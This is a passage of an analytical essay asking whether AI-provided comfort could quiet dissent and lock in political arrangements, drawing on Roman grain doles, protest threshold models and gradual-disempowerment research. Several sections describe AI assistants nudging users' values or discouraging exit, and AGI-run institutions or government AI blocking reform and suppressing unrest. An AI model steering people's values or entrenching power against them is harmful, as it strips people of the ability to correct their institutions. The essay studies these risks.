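The crowds had to be broken up fairly often. In AD 32 the price of grain nearly caused a riot, and for several days people made demands in the theatre more freely than they usually dared with an emperor. Tiberius scolded the Senate and magistrates for failing to restrain them, and pointed out that he imported far more grain than Augustus had. During a shortage under Claudius, a mob in the Forum shouted abuse at him and pelted him with pieces of bread until he escaped into the palace by a back door. Afterwards he did everything he could to bring in grain, even in winter, promising to cover merchants' losses from storms and offering large bounties to people who built ships.

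Rome had free grain and lavish games, but crowds still protested over grievances other than food, and it took troops to stop them. In AD 61 a slave murdered the prefect of the city, and by ancient custom all the slaves in the household had to die. A crowd trying to save them besieged the Senate house and threatened to use stones and firebrands. Nero lined the road with soldiers, and the executions went ahead. The next year Nero divorced his wife Octavia and married Poppaea. When a rumour spread that he had taken Octavia back, cheering crowds threw down Poppaea's statues, carried Octavia's on their shoulders and poured into the palace, until soldiers drove them out with whips and levelled weapons.

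The games even made protest easier. Hillner (2014), a historian at the University of Sheffield, describes them as occasions when rulers regularly exposed themselves to the people's scrutiny. An emperor who wanted credit for the races had to attend them in front of tens of thousands of his subjects, who shouted requests and objections. When a crowd pestered Caligula at the races, he wished that they had "just one neck". Hillner thinks people were content less because of the games than because their leaders were willing to let the crowd scrutinize their actions and make them change course.

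In 532 the emperor Justinian refused to give way to an unhappy circus crowd in Constantinople, by then the imperial capital. His refusal led to the Nika riot, about a week of violence in which the rebels burned much of the city centre and proclaimed another emperor. Justinian's troops killed more than 30,000 people, according to the historian Procopius. The riot took place in another city five centuries after Augustus, so it is poor evidence about the early empire, but the rival clubs that organised the racing fans had clearly not made them passive.

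### Did the givers want a docile people?

Veyne argued against the cynical reading of bread and circuses in *Le pain et le cirque* (1976), a long book about how rich individuals in Greek and Roman cities paid for baths, temples, banquets and games for the whole community. Silber (2004), in *Entre Marcel Mauss et Paul Veyne*, explains that in Veyne's account some donors gave because their office obliged them to, some gave freely, and some hoped to be remembered after they died. Veyne accepts that gifts often brought prestige, strengthened the ruling class or distracted the poor. But he thinks these uses never fully explain the gifts, because there was always something more, chiefly the donor's pleasure in expressing himself on a grand scale to an appreciative audience. An emperor's generosity also symbolised the relationship between ruler and ruled. The sociologist Enrique Gil Calvo, in an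 essay on bullfighting, notes that Veyne rejected Machiavellian interpretations of bread and circuses as simplistic.

However, we can't infer a gift's effects from the giver's motives. A man who builds public baths to be admired may still make a town grateful and obedient, and a ruler who gives to keep his subjects docile may make them demanding. Silber also finds Veyne's position hard to sustain, because Veyne insists that each kind of gift makes sense only in its own historical setting but traces them all to a single impulse that doesn't depend on setting.

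Some historians of Roman Asia Minor give politics a larger role in public giving than Veyne did. Such giving flourished there from the late first century to the early third, while wealth and power were concentrating in fewer hands. The cities could have managed without the money, but donors received statues, inscriptions and public acclaim that presented them as natural leaders. Their gifts may also have averted conflict with poorer citizens. If so, generosity helped keep the peace, but as part of a bargain in which ordinary citizens had their approval to offer in return.

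### Bread as a right

Romans on the grain list received their ration because they were citizens, whether or not they were poor. Virlouvet accepts that the institution was essentially civic, but warns against treating the grain as a purely political privilege, because it also had material value. People will defend a benefit that is both valuable and a mark of status. Once emperors had taken charge of the supply, people could blame them for a bad harvest, and those who threw bread at Claudius presumably thought he owed them more. Provision therefore gave Romans a new reason to protest, contrary to the usual story that bread and circuses kept them quiet.

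But none of the crowds described here asked for elections to be restored. They asked the emperor for cheaper grain, mercy for the slaves or the return of an empress. Soldiers and courtiers brought down most of the emperors who fell, and another emperor nearly always followed. People can evidently protest about what they receive for centuries without challenging the form of government. The grain and the games may have encouraged this by giving Romans plenty to ask for within the existing system. But they can't have been essential, since most cities in the empire got no free grain from the emperor and lived under the same monarchy for just as long.

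## How could AI provision lower the demand for dissent, exit and reform?

Free grain did not stop Roman crowds from protesting, so comfort doesn't make people quiet automatically. AI provision could still lower the demand for change in at least five ways, each of which depends on a condition that may not hold. A simple rule helps to show how they work. A person joins a protest if

pG + E > C

where p is the chance that joining changes the result, G is what the person would gain from the reform, E is the satisfaction of taking part, and C is the cost in time, money and risk.

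Suppose p is 0.01, G is 1,000, E is 5 and C is 12. Then pG + E is 15, which is more than C, so the person joins. If better services cut G to 400, because the person has less left to gain from reform, pG + E falls to 9 and the person stays at home. Nobody has threatened them, and they would still like the reform. Any G below 700 would have kept them at home.

A p of 0.01 is plausible for a residents' meeting but far too high for a national march. If p is one in a million, pG is a tiny fraction of a point whether G is 1,000 or 400. People who march anyway must do so mostly for E, which includes anger, duty and the pleasure of being among allies. Comfort would therefore have to weaken those feelings to quieten a mass movement, and it's less obvious that a shorter hospital queue would do that.

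### Fewer grievances

The simplest way AI provision could lower the demand for dissent, exit and reform is by reducing grievances. If an AI system shortens queues, corrects tax bills and finds families flats, fewer people have a serious complaint, and those who still have one stand to gain less from reform. This fails if people expect more as they receive more, or if they want something that provision can't supply, such as status or useful work.

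Many people seem to want more than an income. Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. Most workers would leave their jobs if they could keep their full salary as a guaranteed income, but a fifth would stay even if offered 120 per cent of their salary. Only about a quarter valued their work mainly for the money. The rest cared most about purpose, company or status, and the proportions were similar among rich and poor. Jacobs also cites earlier research in which workers displaced by technology drifted towards populist parties despite receiving welfare payments.

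These answers were hypothetical, and people who lose a sense of purpose won't necessarily look for it in politics. Of the workers motivated mainly by money, 79 per cent said they would spend their time on leisure or travel, as the comfort theory would predict. But the belief that the political system is "rigged" rose most steeply with the expectation that AI would damage jobs in their industry among workers who valued purpose, company or status. An AI economy could meet everyone's material needs and still give people a new grievance.

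### More to lose

Provision can also raise C, because people who live well have more to lose from a strike that interrupts deliveries or a new government that might break a working system. In the example, raising C from 12 to 16 keeps the person at home even if G is still 1,000. C can rise without any threat, because the person may expect change to go badly.

The mechanism fails if people are sure of keeping what they have. Someone with a guaranteed home and income can risk being sacked for striking. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter similarly expected teachers without tenure to be slower to strike than those with it. Secure provision could therefore lower G and C together. If G falls to 400 but C falls from 12 to 8, the person joins the protest, since 9 is more than 8. A ruler who wanted a quiet population would do better to offer generous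 benefits that seem easy to lose.

### One complaint at a time

Suppose a tenant with a damp flat asks an AI assistant for help. The assistant finds the relevant clause in the lease, writes to the landlord and gets the wall repaired. The neighbours get their walls repaired the same way, and nobody learns that the whole building is damp. Each tenant now has little to gain from a campaign. Anyone who still wants one has no obvious allies, so p is lower too.

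This mechanism can work only for problems that can be solved for one person at a time. An assistant can get one tenant's wall repaired, but it can't lower a city's rents or clean a river for just one household. The mechanism also fails if people keep telling each other about their problems, or if the assistant tells a tenant that forty others in the building have complained.

Public question-and-answer sites offer a partial test, because people who ask questions there can see who else has the same problem. Stack Overflow, where programmers help one another, received 108,563 new questions in November 2022, the month ChatGPT was released, and 25,566 in December 2024. *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (2026) gives these figures but treats AI as having sped up the decline, not as its only cause. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) notes that the same reasoning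 may have moved to private chats and other less visible places. A programmer who gets an answer there would lose nothing, but people would stop discovering that they share a problem.

However, programming errors are rarely political grievances. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, studied questions closer to the tenant's. They compared 26 Reddit communities where people ask for advice about things like law, money and health with 90 hobby communities. After ChatGPT's release, posts in the advice communities rose by an estimated 5.1 per cent relative to the hobby ones, and the data ruled out a fall of more than 3.4 per cent. AI-written posts increased far too little to hide the declines that earlier studies had reported.

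Ibrahim and Zaki also show how easily such studies can mistake an existing trend for an effect of AI. Posts in communities for idle curiosity fell by 18 per cent relative to the hobby communities, but the curiosity communities had already been shrinking at about that rate for years. Their main comparison ends in May 2023, when AI assistants were much weaker and fewer people used them. So there is some evidence that programmers stopped asking one another for help in public, but none here that tenants or patients did.

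### Why leave?

Someone deciding whether to leave an institution compares it with the alternatives. If a family values its present school at 45 and a rival school at 60, minus 10 for the trouble of moving, it leaves, because 50 is more than 45. If AI tutors raise the value of the present school to 55, the family stays, even though the rival is as good as before. The rival may then lose so many pupils that it closes, leaving the next family with no other school to move to.

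But if the rival gets equally good tutors and both schools gain 10, the family still leaves. The mechanism therefore works only if one provider pulls ahead of the others, for example because it holds years of records about each child that the others can't get. AI could also make leaving easier by transferring the records and filling in the forms.

The advice AI assistants give may also discourage people from leaving. *Recognition Without Authorization* (van Nuenen, 2026) compared four AI models' advice on 11,565 posts from a Reddit relationship-advice community with the top-voted human replies. On a scale of how far the language favoured leaving over staying, the human replies scored 0.58 and the models between 0.20 and 0.40. The gap was wider on 153 posts where commenters overwhelmingly favoured leaving, many of them about controlling behaviour or infidelity. On those posts, the human replies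 scored 0.87 and the models between 0.34 and 0.57. In one case, a husband monitored his wife's phone and timed her trips to the grocery store. The top reply told her to start planning her exit, while one model suggested couples counselling.

The models often identified the same harm as the commenters but recommended acting on it less often. If they gave similar advice about bad employers or failing schools, they could reduce exit without anyone intending it. However, van Nuenen chose this community because its members are unusually quick to say "leave", so the models' greater caution may be sensible. All four models were also low-cost and well behind the best now available.

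### Advice that changes what people want

The mechanisms so far don't change people's underlying values, but AI could also do that. When someone asks an assistant about a job offer, a family quarrel or a vote, the assistant chooses which considerations to mention. Over thousands of conversations, the person might come to care more about private life and less about how the country is run. An AI companion could also provide some of the company that people used to find at a union branch, making meetings less satisfying and lowering E. For this to produce lasting political stasis, the influence has to persist and push most people away from politics.

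In an experiment with 200 American adults, reported in *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026), conversations with AI briefly shifted people's priorities towards personal rather than social concerns. Participants wrote advice for people facing real dilemmas. Some first talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, while others read a fixed text written by AI. The researchers told the models not to recommend anything or promote any values. In a questionnaire straight afterwards, the shift was still between 0.37 and 0.51 standard deviations relative to the group that only read. By the next task, which involved no AI, the difference had almost disappeared.

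Someone who talks to an assistant all day might never have time to recover, but the experiment didn't test that. It is also unclear how the shift would affect politics. Most of the shift was towards self-enhancement, which covers achievement and power, and ambitious people often try to change institutions.

Those who control persuasive AI may not want a contented public. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models a ruling group that needs majority support for its policies but doesn't know which policy it will want next. The group can pay to change public opinion, and large shifts cost disproportionately more than small ones. Reversing a policy that 90 per cent of people support means changing the minds of at least 40 per cent of the population, while only a few minds need to change if opinion is evenly split. The group therefore either leaves opinion where it is or moves it closer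 to an even split, and cheaper persuasion makes that move faster. When two rival groups alternate in power, each has some reason to build a larger majority that the other can't easily overturn.

This challenges the assumption that rulers with better propaganda would use it to calm people down. But it doesn't rule out soft lock-in, because the model is about support for particular policies. People could argue furiously about taxes while hardly anyone questioned how the country was governed.

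### How one person can stop a protest

Protesting becomes less risky as more people join, since the police can't arrest everyone. Suppose the risk, C, starts at 12 and falls by half a point for each person already in the street. Someone whose pG + E is 15 will go out alone. If provision lowers that sum to 9, the same person will join only after seven others have. Granovetter calls this number the person's threshold.

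His best-known example is a crowd of 100 people with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 starts, which brings in the person with threshold 1. The two of them bring in the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 have joined. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still start, but nobody would join, and the protest would end with one participant.

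A little comfort can therefore stop a movement if it reaches the right person. The other 99 people are as dissatisfied as before, but 98 of them do nothing. Granovetter warned against inferring what individuals want from what a crowd does. He imagined newspapers describing the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker.

Conversely, if one of the two people with threshold 2 has a bad week and becomes willing to protest second, all 100 protest. A country quietened by provision in this way would look stable, but something trivial could set off mass protest. It would not meet the persistence condition for soft lock-in, because people who wanted change could still bring it about.

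Real people are less predictable than this, which makes it harder for one person to stop a protest in a large group. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) gave each simulated person a small chance of joining too early or failing to join on time. In one test, thresholds followed a bell curve with an average of 25 in groups of 100. Only a quarter of the protests reached nearly everyone without these random errors, but all of them did within about 25 rounds once the errors were added, because someone eventually joined early and kept the protest growing. In groups of 1,000, this took about ten rounds. Very small groups remained unpredictable.

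Comforting a few potential ringleaders probably wouldn't keep a large country quiet for long. Provision would have to raise most people's thresholds, meaning the number of others who must be protesting before they join, so that no one would be close to joining an impulsive protester. AI provision could conceivably do this because it would reach everyone, whereas the Roman grain list covered a fraction of one city. But Granovetter doesn't try to explain where people's preferences come from, so his model can't be used to estimate how likely this is.

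### Quiet from fear and quiet from comfort

Newer work on dissent has the same limit. Daymude, Axelrod and Forrest (2025), in *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship*, model an authority that watches and punishes a population. Each person has a fixed level of desired dissent between 0 and 1, and decides how much of it to express. The authority ignores anything up to its tolerance, τ. The other quantities are the person's boldness, β, the level of surveillance, ν, and the severity of punishment, ψ. If every offence carries the same punishment, people whose desired dissent is at or below τ say everything they want to. Someone who wants to say more does so only if they are bold enough, meaning that β is greater than (1 − ν)ψ, and if their desired dissent exceeds

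(βτ + νψ) / (β − (1 − ν)ψ)

Everyone else censors themselves down to τ.

With a boldness of 2, a tolerance of 0.2, surveillance of 0.5 and a severity of 1, the cut-off is 0.9 divided by 1.5, or 0.6. A person whose desired dissent is 0.8 defies the authority and expresses all of it. If better provision lowers the desire to 0.5, expressed dissent falls further, to 0.2, because the person no longer thinks defiance is worth the punishment. Comfort and fear each account for half of the drop in expressed dissent. If provision instead lowers the desire to 0.2, the person also expresses 0.2 but hides no dissent. An observer who saw only what people said in public couldn't tell these two cases apart.

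In simulations with 100,000 people, an authority that began with moderate policies and adjusted them step by step often ended up suppressing nearly all dissent. It first tolerated almost everything, then lowered its tolerance while increasing surveillance and punishment. If people were bold enough early on, it usually kept tolerating them instead. In the model, the authority's most effective policy is to tolerate no dissent, monitor everything and threaten punishment so severe that nobody dissents and it never has to punish anyone. Such a regime would look peaceful because people were too afraid to dissent.

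Soft lock-in is about how desired dissent itself might fall. Daymude and colleagues leave changes in desired dissent to future work, but they ran a preliminary analysis in which people moved towards the average of their neighbours' desires. Most people in the model begin with little desire to dissent, so the few committed dissidents nearly always moved towards the quiet majority unless they were exceptionally well connected. The change comes from neighbours rather than comfort, but the result suggests that provision might not have to win over every dissident directly.

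### What institutions learn from complaints

An institution that nobody complains about or leaves may be excellent, but it has fewer ways to find out when it no longer is. Smith and Hill (2026), in *Exit, Voice, and Institutional Change in Reddit*, tested how much complaints and departures each matter, using 316 Reddit communities that had been through a public conflict over their moderators, the volunteers who set and enforce the rules. They measured voice as the number of negative comments about moderators per day, and exit as the share of active members who stopped posting for at least three weeks. They then checked whether the rules or the moderators changed during the same period, typically about a month.

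Communities with more complaints were more likely to change their rules or moderators, but departures were only weakly linked to change. A community with 0.10 negative comments a day had a 22 per cent chance of making such a change, compared with 38 per cent for an otherwise similar one with 1.23. The chance was 32 per cent when no active members left and 33 per cent when 2.2 per cent did. Complaints did not seem to matter more when more people were leaving. Smith and Hill suggest that moderators can learn what is wrong from a complaint, whereas people leave for many different reasons. Members of a sports community, for example, may leave when the season ends.

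The study is correlational, and some of the influence may run the other way, since unpopular new rules provoke complaints. But voice was also associated with change in the following period, which reverse causation explains less well. The study also counts a new rule as a change whether it satisfies critics or silences them.

If the pattern holds elsewhere, freedom to leave is a weak safeguard once people stop complaining. A housing office could lose 2 per cent of its tenants every year and learn very little from their leaving. AI systems might supply the missing information by recording what people ask for and where they get stuck, possibly in more detail than any complaints office. But only the operator would see this information and could decide whether to share it, whereas a public complaint informs other tenants as well as the landlord.

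### AI also makes it cheaper to object

One objection is that AI also lowers C, as it plainly has for complaints in Britain. 凤凰网's *AI几分钟生成投诉信件，英国公共机构陷入“AI堵塞”核查困境* (2026), a Chinese summary of a report in The Guardian, describes public bodies struggling with letters that take minutes to generate and far longer to answer. An association of local-government lawyers said that most complaints had grown to ten times their former length, and that one ran to about 200 pages. A caseworker for a member of parliament estimated that half the office's emails involved AI. *Social services see increase in complaints written by AI* (Lewis, 2026) reports that a Welsh council has noticed the same trend in complaints about care for adults and children.

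For now, AI seems to be producing more voice, the opposite of what soft lock-in would require. But these people have AI that helps them complain and do not yet have AI that fixes what they complain about. This is evidence against the idea that merely having AI assistants makes people passive, but we can infer much less from it about a society where the council's own systems work very well.

Complaints that are easier to write may also achieve less. When a letter took an evening to write, officials could assume that the sender cared. Some British bodies now impose word limits or fixed forms, and Wiltshire Council is considering using AI to summarise long emails and draft first replies. If officials pay less attention to each letter, p falls along with C. Most of the letters also concern one person's parking fine or planning application, so many people can complain without organising.

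AI can help with organising too. Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Inequality*, expect that AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, could draft policy proposals and run campaigns for groups that can't afford staff. *Puppets or partners?* (2026) considers a similar argument for networks in which AI helps many real people post coordinated messages. Alone, these people would be drowned out, but together they might have something like the bargaining power of a trade union. *Why do we need social singularity?* points out that many of the workers AI displaces are highly skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than the workers displaced by earlier machines.

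Under the decision rule, a person who has lost their grievance may still take part in dissent if the cost is low enough. If G falls to zero and E is still 5, the person will join any action with a cost below 5. To prevent this, comfort would have to remove the enjoyment of protest as well as the reason for it. But marching, striking and refusing to pay rent still have high costs, and an AI agent can't do them on anyone's behalf.

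AI may also give the advantage to those whom dissenters oppose. Sharp and colleagues warn that wealthy groups could use many more agents to flood public consultations and run influence campaigns, and *Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that governments with advanced AI might predict and stop unrest before it has any effect. Much depends on who controls the tools. For example, a tenants' union that plans its rent strike with an AI agent relies on the agent's supplier, which might also run the housing office.

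## What would make the quiet permanent?

A contented public can change its mind, so contentment alone doesn't make political stasis permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) scores human influence over civilisation from 0 (no meaningful influence) to 1 (strong influence). People with a low score might still be numerous and rich. But the score only measures influence at one time, and disempowerment is permanent only if people have also lost every realistic means of restoring their influence. Ordinary Romans would have scored very low under the emperors, but the emperors' rule eventually ended.

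### How quiet periods have ended

Nearly every political order so far has eventually changed. MacAskill doesn't find this reassuring, because a roulette ball also moves unpredictably until it settles. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI could weaken four things that have brought governments down.

Foreigners are the most obvious threat to a lasting regime. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years because Germany lost a war. Foreigners can also unsettle a regime by living better. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system because people in non-totalitarian countries were plainly richer and happier. Under a world government, there would be no outsiders to fear or envy. MacAskill adds that technology might make defence so much easier than attack that no country could conquer another, although people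 could still envy their neighbours.

Leaders also die, and their successors have ideas of their own. Caplan thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. AI systems needn't age, and better medicine might keep human rulers alive too. This may matter less than it seems. An analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg indicates that the average dictator would hold power only four years longer if nobody aged. In democracies, the steady arrival of new voters probably changes politics more than the death of any leader.

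New technology can favour new values. Farming brought people together in larger groups and probably made them more accepting of hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. These upheavals would stop once people had invented everything important. They might stop mattering sooner if one group became so dominant that no invention could help a rival catch up. But Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also think AGI could make technology and society change exceptionally fast, so a quiet society might have to survive much turmoil first.

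Rebellions often succeed because soldiers or officials join them or choose not to stop them. If AI systems loyal to the regime replaced those soldiers and officials, nobody in those posts could defect.

Economic crisis should worry a government that relies on comfort, because people who support a system for what it supplies have less reason to support it when the supplies run out. MacAskill expects advanced AI to improve forecasting, manage floods, droughts and disease, and help leaders avoid unnecessary mistakes. That would make shortages rarer. These abilities wouldn't help much if the AI systems themselves broke down, since a population that relied on them for everything would notice at once.

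### Rulers who need nobody

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit and five colleagues argue that states and economies serve people for two reasons. The first is that people can vote, boycott and choose what to buy. The second, less visible reason is that states and economies have never been able to run without people. Even a dictator needs people to staff the police. Drawing on the sociologist Charles Tilly, they argue that governments that needed skilled workers had a reason to build schools, and governments that needed willing soldiers had a reason to extend political rights.

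Citizens' leverage over their rulers depends on how much the rulers would lose if citizens withdrew their work, taxes, military service or consent. Suppose human work produces 60 per cent of a country's output, roughly the share of American GDP that goes to labour. A month-long general strike then reduces the year's output by about 5 per cent. If AI does nearly everything and human work produces only 3 per cent, the same strike reduces output by a quarter of one per cent, and the government can wait for it to end. *Democracy isn’t ready for the AI revolution*, a 2026 forum post, suggests that ordinary people have had historically unusual leverage since industrialisation, when factories gathered workers in cities and states came to depend on mass taxation and mass armies. If so, democracy's survival over that period is weak evidence that it would survive without those conditions.

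Taxing AI profits to pay everyone an income could replace lost wages, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that it would make people depend more on the state just as the state comes to depend less on them. A government that collects money from AI companies and hands it out has economic leverage over its citizens, much as the government of an oil state does. People could still be very comfortable. Kulveit and colleagues describe a "relative disempowerment" in which crime falls, services improve and people stay rich in absolute terms while their share of economic influence shrinks.

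No ruler has to want this outcome. A state that keeps humans in its army and civil service might fall behind rivals that don't, so even a government that values its citizens' influence has a reason to automate.

However, people can lose this kind of leverage and keep their influence. Retired people don't strike or serve in armies, but elected governments are very reluctant to cut their pensions, because pensioners have votes and younger voters expect to become pensioners. Losing leverage therefore matters most if people have no other source of power.

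### Owners and voters

Tom Davidson of Forethought argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that people could keep their power by owning capital. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the people who own capital. If they do earn wages, competition among AI workers that anyone can copy might drive those wages down to subsistence, and governments could tax whatever was left at more than 50 per cent. To avoid permanent dependence on the state, Davidson suggests that the government give everyone some money from AI taxes, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the returns.

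Kulveit replied in the comments that property rights seem very stable to people in Britain and the United States but depend on the state to enforce them. His example was Britain's tax authority, which still collects revenue in the king's name. It descends from customs offices of about the thirteenth century, when the king had a real say in what they collected and could spend the proceeds. Another commenter objected that English kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I was executed, James II was deposed, and later kings gave way because they knew the same could happen to them. This is a good objection to the analogy, but it doesn't show that property is safe without a friendly state.

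Owners can also fall behind the rest of the economy without losing any of their wealth. Beren Millidge (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, compares people who live off AI capital to the feudal aristocracy at the time of the Industrial Revolution, whose land did not keep them dominant in an economy built on factories. Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, note that the best returns increasingly go to investors in private companies. When they wrote, an American couldn't invest directly in the AI company xAI through a retirement account, but the sultan of Oman could. If the economy grew by 30 per cent a year and ordinary savings by 20 per cent, savers would be about six times as rich after ten years, but their share of the economy would have fallen by more than half. AI companies could narrow the gap by listing their shares on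 public exchanges.

Davidson accepts that most people might lose power, but claims it would end up with a small number of human owners, executives and officials. He guesses that if developers solve the problem of making AI do what people intend (alignment), a future in which every human loses power is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. This is a serious objection to the idea that humanity as a whole would lose control, but a much weaker one to soft lock-in, because a society with a contented majority in which only a few hundred people can change anything would still fit the working definition.

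Votes are the other possible safeguard. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, answers the worry about disempowerment by pointing out that humans will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. In Zershaaneh Qureshi's summary, Forethought researcher Rose Hadshar thinks elections, laws and the right to strike could all formally survive but stop having much effect. Kulveit and colleagues describe how this might happen, with politicians asking AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is, until voters are choosing between people who decide very little.

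Davidson sees nothing wrong with that if the AI systems are well aligned, because they would be more competent than politicians and have better motives. Kulveit asks in response whom they are aligned to. If government AI systems serve the president, the country has become a personal dictatorship. If they serve the state as an institution, perhaps no human has any real power over them. Davidson then asks why AI systems that serve the state wouldn't pursue its formal goals, such as protecting its people. They might well do so, but a state can protect its people thoroughly without letting them change it.

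Davidson also suggests giving everyone an AI that represents their political interests. Kulveit supports this, but argues in *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* that it isn't the whole solution and that most economic remedies ignore where people's preferences come from. A representative that faithfully reports what its owner wants offers little protection if the owner has learned from a lifetime of AI-made culture to want nothing different.

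### Forgetting how to govern

People who keep their votes and their savings may still lack the knowledge to use them. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (Sahoo, 2026) calls one version of this a capacity cascade. Institutions keep moving money and experts from long-term work to the latest crisis, and analysts leave when they can't finish anything. Once expertise falls below a critical level, rebuilding it would mean spending heavily on people who are slower than the AI systems already doing the job. No sensible budget committee would approve that, so the loss becomes permanent even though nobody chose it.

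In Sahoo's simulations, human capacity falls below the point of no return within 15 to 20 years. Formal rights to contest AI decisions and guaranteed attention for important problems only delay this to 25 to 35 years. These figures come from equations Sahoo chose, not observations of real institutions, so they are poor evidence about timing. The simulated decline also begins with outrage and constant emergencies, which is nearly the opposite of a comfortable society.

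A comfortable society could lose its skills more simply. Kulveit and colleagues point out that people stop training for work they expect machines to take over, so skills can begin to disappear before the machines arrive. People who then try to take back control may suffer for it. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours imagines a company board that overrules its AI advisers, after which the share price plummets because the AI had the better strategy. A few experiences like that would discourage most boards from overruling their advisers again.

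Still, people can relearn what they have forgotten. An honest AI tutor could presumably train a new generation of tax lawyers in a few years, and Sahoo proposes preserving such skills by reserving some important decisions for humans, even though they would decide more slowly. Lost capacity is permanent only if people won't pay for retraining or can't trust the teacher.

### Comforts that are hard to give up

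In *The Closing Window* (2026), Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development, one of which is dependence. The more the economy, the armed forces and daily life rely on AI, the more immediate harm restraint would do. People may also be fond of their AI companions or hope for medical breakthroughs, and investors will have spent huge sums expecting progress to continue. Barnett thinks dependence and the political influence of AI companies make each other worse.

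He rates dependence as difficult to reverse but reserves "almost impossible" for five purely technical developments, such as the release of a catastrophically dangerous model or the discovery of much cheaper ways to train one. Public support could also disappear if AI takes people's jobs or criminals misuse it. Governments could make restraint much less painful by stopping companies from training more powerful systems while letting everyone keep the ones they have. That option is less useful to people who object to how existing systems govern them, because they would have to give up those systems.

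### Institutions that keep their goals

Human institutions drift because the people who run them forget, disagree and die. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that an institution run by AGI could avoid this. A dominant government might do it as follows:

1. It trains an AGI to understand a constitution in great detail, including how it applies to unusual cases.
2. It gives that AGI, or other AI systems that answer to it, control of the police and the army.
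3. It stores copies in many places, so that no single accident can destroy them all.
4. When the working systems face a new or important question, it starts up a fresh copy of the original and asks what that copy would do.

MacAskill compares the last step to raising the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask them what the American Constitution means, instead of leaving the question to the Supreme Court.

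Copies also protect against random mistakes. If each copy has a 1 per cent chance of error, and the errors are independent, a majority vote of five copies will be wrong about once in 100,000 decisions. Adding copies reduces the risk quickly. But five copies with the same flaw in their training would all give the same wrong answer.

Drift is harder to rule out than copying errors. An AI system has to keep learning to be useful, and what it learns might change its values. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest frequent resets, supervision by other AI systems and, in the extreme case, a ban on any reasoning that might lead to new values, which would end progress in philosophy. They think it more likely than not that an institution could eliminate nearly all internal drift, but admit that they can't identify and exclude every source. The plan also assumes that someone has solved alignment. If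 nobody has, they think misaligned AI systems could end up in charge instead.

An institution like this could preserve nearly any goal, including a kind one. If its goal were to keep everyone healthy, housed and entertained, it might treat a popular reform that would make life harder for a decade as a threat, and politely block the reform for as long as the institution lasted.

### Children who approve

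The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances as older scientists die and a new generation replaces them. MacAskill thinks the same may be true of moral progress. If so, moral progress could stop once people can choose the next generation's values, by designing AI beings or by selecting their children's preferences. A dictator could use this power to create loyal subjects, but parents could produce much the same stasis by each making sure that their children share the values of the day.

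People might also make their own values permanent. MacAskill imagines a believer who chooses to become incapable of doubting their religion. He expects there could be strong social pressure to make certain opinions unthinkable.

The working definition of soft lock-in excludes people who were designed to approve of their society, but a society could begin with soft lock-in and later start creating such people. Contented parents might well want contented children, and might think it kind to create a child who could never be unhappy with the world. The technology is speculative, particularly for biological children, but it would do more than anything else discussed here to remove the demand for change.

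### Would elites want a settled public?

In Kunievsky's model, a single ruling group gains from a divided public. Once opinion reaches an even split, the group keeps it there for good. The rulers can then tip the majority either way with almost no effort, so their control is stable even though nobody is content.

Two groups that take turns in power may each prefer a large majority for their own side. Suppose a rival values getting its policy at 1 unit, and changing the minds of a share x of the public costs 10x² units. The rival then gains from moving at most 32 per cent of the public, so a majority of 82 per cent is safe from it. Kunievsky calls this a "semi-lock". If AI cuts the cost to 4x², the rival can move up to half the public without a loss, and even unanimous support is only just safe. If the cost falls to 2x², no majority is safe.

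In this model, cheaper persuasion makes opinion harder to lock in if rivals can use it too. It helps make a group's rule permanent when only that group has it and never has to hand over power.

### Lock-in escape velocity

None of these mechanisms has to work perfectly from the start. MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders can at first be fairly sure of staying in power for only 10 years. They use those years to secure the next 20, and those 20 to secure the next 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity", by analogy with a rocket moving too fast to fall back.

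The trend in a regime's chance of reversal matters more than the starting point. Suppose each regime in a large group has a 5 per cent chance of reversal in its first decade. In one case the chance stays at 5 per cent, and in the other it halves every decade.

| Time since the start | Regimes left if the chance stays at 5% | Regimes left if the chance halves every decade |
|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 77% | 91% |
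| 100 years | 60% | 90% |
| 200 years | 36% | 90% |
| 500 years | 8% | 90% |

If the chance of reversal stays constant, half the regimes are gone in about 135 years and eventually they all go, whereas about 90 per cent are never reversed if the chance keeps halving. Permanence therefore requires the chance to keep falling, and a low but constant chance isn't enough. If it halves until it reaches 0.1 per cent a decade and then stays there, half the regimes are gone after about 6,000 years, which is longer than any government has lasted, and the rest eventually follow.

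Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman make a similar argument about cost. A government could buy a few decades of stability first and add to it later, before it had all the technology or knew exactly what it wanted to preserve. Lock-in might therefore have no clear date. Barnett sees the same difficulty in restraining AI, since nobody knows how to recognise the point of no return in advance.

The chance of reversal could also rise. A government that hears no complaints may make worse and worse mistakes, and officials who have never faced a crisis may handle one badly. For the quiet to last, AI would have to reduce these risks faster than the quiet increased them.

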